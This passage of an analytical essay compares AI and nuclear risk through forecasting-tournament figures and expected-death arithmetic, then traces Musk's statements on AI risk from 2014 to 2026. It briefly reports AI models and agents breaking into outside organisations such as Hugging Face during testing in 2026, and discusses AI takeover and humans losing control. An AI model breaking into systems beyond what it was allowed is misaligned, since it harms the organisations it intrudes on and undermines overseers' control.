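| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
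| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. For the period up to 2030, they considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of both. The experts considered AI the more likely cause of both by 2100. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 8% and of nuclear extinction at 0.55%.

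These nuclear figures cover every nuclear state, whereas Musk named only North Korea. This strengthens his case on extinction, because North Korea's share of the risk cannot exceed the total. For catastrophe by 2100, North Korea would have to account for more than half of all nuclear risk to match the superforecasters' figure for AI, which is hard to believe of a country with about 25 warheads. For catastrophe by 2030, it would have to account for only a fiftieth.

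There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they were paid to persuade one another. Readers discussing the announcement were more worried by a companion survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the participants, but nobody had measured it.

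Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament's record therefore doesn't show which group to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using nearly the same definition of catastrophe, and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI comes to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, those figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

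The panel gave no separate nuclear figure. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, which leaves at most about a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%, so nuclear war could still be the larger risk. AI in that scenario is "a capable assistant to human workers", but agents that break into outside organisations already seem to be more than that.

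Christiano is well outside this consensus. An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, so his warning doesn't strictly conflict with the panel's estimate of 1% by 2030, but probably few of the experts shared his alarm about the next three years.

### Expected deaths

The two risks can be compared by their expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of a war that would kill 2 million people, which gives 200,000 expected deaths. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so an extinction risk of 200,000 ÷ 7.5 billion, or about 0.0027% (1 in 37,500), has the same expected deaths.

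Other illustrative inputs move the break-even point a good deal:

| Illustrative war | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Equivalent chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional, low toll | 25% | 30,000 | 7,500 | 0.0001% |
| Conventional, high toll | 25% | 300,000 | 75,000 | 0.001% |
| Nuclear | 10% | 2 million | 200,000 | 0.0027% |
| Nuclear, certain to happen | 100% | 2 million | 2 million | 0.027% |

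Over one year, North Korea was the greater risk, assuming that the 10% applied to the following twelve months. The superforecasters' 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, spread evenly over about eight years, comes to fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year, about a two-hundredth of the war's figure. The AI experts' 0.02% gives nearly 190,000 a year, almost as many as the war. But both groups were forecasting from 2022, and the risk must have been lower in the year after August 2017, when the leading systems were much weaker.

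Over the rest of the century, the ranking reverses. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to 28.5 million expected deaths, 14 times the toll of the nuclear war in the table even if that war were certain to happen. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave only 0.088%, which still implies more than three times the toll. But a 14-fold difference is not secure when a change of wording can move the public's answers a millionfold. Expected deaths also leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, which many people consider the main reason to treat extinction as a separate kind of loss.

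Neither disaster has happened since 2017, but that is weak evidence of how likely either was. Someone who put the chance of war at 10% also thought peace was 90% likely. Even with estimates as far apart as Haass's 50% and Walt's 5%, the absence of war favours Walt's by less than two to one, because it was 95% likely on his estimate and 50% likely on Haass's.

The years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence about AI, because hardly anyone expected it to cause extinction by now. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and one who puts it at 0.0001% would both have expected people to still be here in 2026. Also, if extinction had happened, nobody would be left to record it.

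Christiano's warning will be easier to test because it has a date. Suppose "high" means 50%, and a reader now finds Christiano and a sceptic who says 1% equally credible. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that reader should favour the sceptic by about two to one.

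## Musk's statements on AI risk from 2014 to 2026

Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014, three years before the North Korea tweet. Since 2024 he has also estimated the probability of a bad outcome from AI, usually at 10 to 20%, though he has not been consistent about what that outcome is. His views on what to do about the danger have changed much more.

### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

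On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet appears in Metz (2018), *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. The claim is milder than it sounds, because "potentially" makes it about how bad AI could get, and Musk gave no likelihood or date.

That October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. His best-known line from the talk is the title of an article by Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

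Mark Zuckerberg thought this was alarmist. On 19 November 2014 he hosted Musk for dinner in Palo Alto with two researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other executives, who tried to change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who ran the lab. A few weeks later, Metz reports, Musk phoned LeCun and asked for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk was already recruiting AI researchers while warning about AI. The two are consistent if the danger comes from superintelligence, because software that steers a car is not superintelligent.

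In January 2017, Musk joined a nine-person panel at a conference in Asilomar, California. When the panellists were asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible, everyone before him said yes. Musk jokingly said "No", and the audience laughed. He later added, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." If those are the only two options, only collapse will prevent superintelligence. So the fatalism that people noticed in him in 2026 had begun before the North Korea tweet.

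In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, he dropped the "potentially" and called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". This claim is bolder than the 2017 tweet because it covers every country's nuclear weapons. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would have agreed with him about the risk of extinction by 2100, but not about the risk of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Musk still wanted the regulator he had asked the governors for.

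### Probabilities

| Date | Musk's figure | Event | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2017 | 5–10% | People succeed in making AI safe | None given |
| March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given |
| March 2025 | 10–20% | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years |
| Later in 2025 | About 10% | An outcome "like Terminator" | None given |
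| July 2026 | Not zero | Harm from AI and robots | None given |
| December 2026 | Not zero | A superintelligence destroys all or nearly all of humanity | None given |

In November 2017, Rolling Stone reported that Musk put the chance of making AI safe at 5 to 10%. The implied 90 to 95% chance of failure doesn't show that his fear has since fallen to a fifth or less of what it was, because he didn't say what would count as safe, and AI could be unsafe in many ways that leave most people alive.

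At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk, 10 to 20%, and that the likely benefits outweighed it. In Riyadh that October, he used the same range for the chance "that it goes bad", according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*.

Musk's only figure with a deadline comes from Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, and the sources disagree about its date and wording. Cruz described the conversation on television in September 2026, and TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) placed it "back in January". The Singju Post, which published a transcript, dates it to 17 March 2025. The March date must be right, because the speakers discuss the first 50 days of a presidency that began on 20 January 2025.

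In the transcript, Musk answers "maybe 10%" and then "10 years". The Spectator reported that week that he said 20%, or maybe 10%, in five to ten years. The Spectator's version is more likely to be accurate, since Musk went on to call the glass "80 to 90% full". Cruz used the phrase about killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk gave similar odds, without a deadline, in *The Future, Engineered*, an interview at the X Takeover event later in 2025.

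Even 10% within ten years is far above the forecasts of most experts. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of annihilation amounts to 800 million expected deaths, 400 times the toll of a nuclear war certain to kill 2 million. By that estimate, AI poses vastly more risk than North Korea, but Musk gave it in 2025 and never showed how he arrived at it.

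Musk gave the same range for the chance that AI goes badly and the chance that it kills everyone, which is a good reason not to treat the range as a forecast. The first chance must be at least as high as the second, and is probably much higher. He seems to use the range to convey that he is seriously worried but expects things to turn out well.

In Riyadh, Musk had said "The chance is not zero" right after giving the figure. In 2026 he repeated the phrase without the figure, which left a claim almost anyone could agree with. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave Fortune (2026) the same answer in August, in an article that described Musk as consistently painting a "utopian picture" of AI.

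### OpenAI, xAI and SB 1047

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI said his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a power struggle in which Musk had wanted to be chief executive with majority control, and both accounts could be true.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that month, and he launched it in July. xAI had nothing close to GPT-4, so a pause would not have restricted its work and would have given it time to catch up. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he meant what he signed, though he may well have.

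In August 2024 Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have applied to his own company, xAI, though he called it "a tough call". The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and let the state's attorney general sue over severe harms. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

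### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and testified in Oakland on 28 April 2026. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and that he wanted a *Star Trek* future instead of a *Terminator* one. Roytburg also reports Musk saying that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life. Musk described nearly the same danger as he had in 2014, that machines would become smarter than people and that the machines and their owners might not care whether people survived.

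Musk testified that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge, but did not attack the fears themselves, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Musk later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He did not have to say more about it because SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was in the legally required quiet period before a planned share sale.

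Musk also said that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. By that reasoning, xAI couldn't be safe either. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a lab's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI itself publishes these reports, which it calls model cards. Axios pointed out that nobody had yet brought up xAI's chatbot, Grok, which has posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. These harms are far less serious than extinction, but they make it harder to believe that xAI is the careful lab.

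"We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at the OpenAI trial, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, insisted that the risk was real and cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The judge replied that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in the same field "despite these risks". She added that some people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands, TechRadar reported.

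On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had run out. It did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict settled nothing about OpenAI's mission or Musk's motives. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported.

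Savitt's charge of self-interest does not explain Musk's warnings in 2014, when he had no AI lab to promote, or his support for SB 1047. It fits his 2026 statements better. In April, while suing a competitor, Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone. In July, talking about his own plans, he recommended looking on the bright side. The statements are compatible, since a good outcome can be likely while a terrible one remains possible, but each time he emphasized the outcome that suited his interests.

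### "Join the club"

Musk made the July remark in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist. He recorded it the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

By 2026 Musk expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years, and thought humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten. He argued that the gap between AI and people would be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and he could not imagine chimpanzees being in charge of us. These remarks are taken from the fullest text, a Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *Маск объяснил, когда человечество утратит контроль над ИИ. Время на исходе* (2026). Musk was now predicting the loss of control that he had wanted governments to prevent as a disaster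 in 2017, and he thought the most likely result was abundance for everyone.

Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his 10 to 20% figure. He agreed that he had said it, but would now say only that the risk was not zero. When she pressed him, he replied that everyone dies in the long run and brought up the heat death of the universe. 赵's report *马斯克最新访谈* puts the figure in a heading as if he had reaffirmed it, but in the transcript below, only Minton Beddoes gives the number.

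She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up. He said he would, and that all anyone could do was reduce the chance of a bad outcome. It's a brave answer, but a rocket passenger chooses to take the risk, and nobody has asked the other 8 billion people whether they accept the risk from AI.

Musk justified building AI anyway by saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so he could either "be sad about it or join the club". He also said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the likely outcome is so good. This second argument depends on how large the risk is, and Musk would no longer say how large he thought it was. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in return for abundance, but far fewer would accept one in five.

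The argument that AI is unstoppable is stronger, since no single person or company could stop it. But Musk's answer to this problem in 2017 was a regulator that could make every company pause at once. He also told Minton Beddoes that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that this had sped AI up, contrary to his intentions. If he is right that two labs founded partly for safety sped AI up, a third probably will too.

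On 20 October, in a podcast with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, he explained why he was taking part. He said the existential risk remained, but an insider, unlike a bystander, can try to correct the technology's course. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the podcast, he also says that to make AI safe, developers should make it seek the truth, never force it to lie, and make it curious, because a curious AI would find a living civilization more interesting than an empty universe.

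Curiosity seems a thin protection to me only if it has to do all the work, and Musk gives it most of the work.

People are curious about chimpanzees and have kept many in laboratories. Musk's comparison was with chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whose keepers mostly leave them alone.

### Rivals as inspectors

Musk still wants AI models checked before public release, but he no longer wants to start with a government agency. In the Economist interview, he proposed that leading labs meet every week or two to discuss safety, and that each lab give its competitors a week or two to examine a new model before releasing it. If the competitors found a danger and the developer ignored it, the government would step in. He argued that few officials understand the technology well enough to judge a model, while competitors have the skill and a motive to find faults.

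He repeated the idea at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September, and included Meta and the leading Chinese companies. He said labs should stop assessing their own work and could make the change immediately, without waiting for a new regulator. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) also reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month calling for slower progress, Musk reposted it and wrote that Amodei was right. Musk later explained that he agreed about the risk but did not endorse the whole plan.

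At the same event he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic staff for talking of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. The joke was fair but also applied to him, since he had given odds of 10 to 20% himself and SpaceX, which included xAI, had been preparing to sell shares that spring.

By October he was telling Isaacson that legislation takes years while models change in weeks. He said that if a competitor found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the model's developer would have to delay the release and fix the problem.

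Such a scheme could start sooner than a new agency, and rivals would probably find faults that officials missed. But a rival has a motive to exaggerate faults, and two labs could agree to go easy on each other. Musk told Isaacson that his company had recently supplied Anthropic with computing power, so it would be inspecting a customer. He also thought OpenAI would be hard to include because he doesn't trust it. A check just before release would come too late to prevent accidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing. The scheme also needs someone who can stop a company that ignores a warning, so it depends on the kind of regulator Musk asked for in 2017.

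In an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk said a global thermonuclear war would set civilization back for a while, whereas an out-of-control superintelligence might destroy all or nearly all of humanity, and the chance of that was not zero. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reports the remarks. He ranked the two by how much harm they could do, much as he had in 2014, and didn't say which was more likely.

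In the same interview, which 虎嗅网 translated at length, he said humans should remain as a safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He still liked the future in Iain M. Banks's novels best, though he had warned in 2017 that nobody could count on it.
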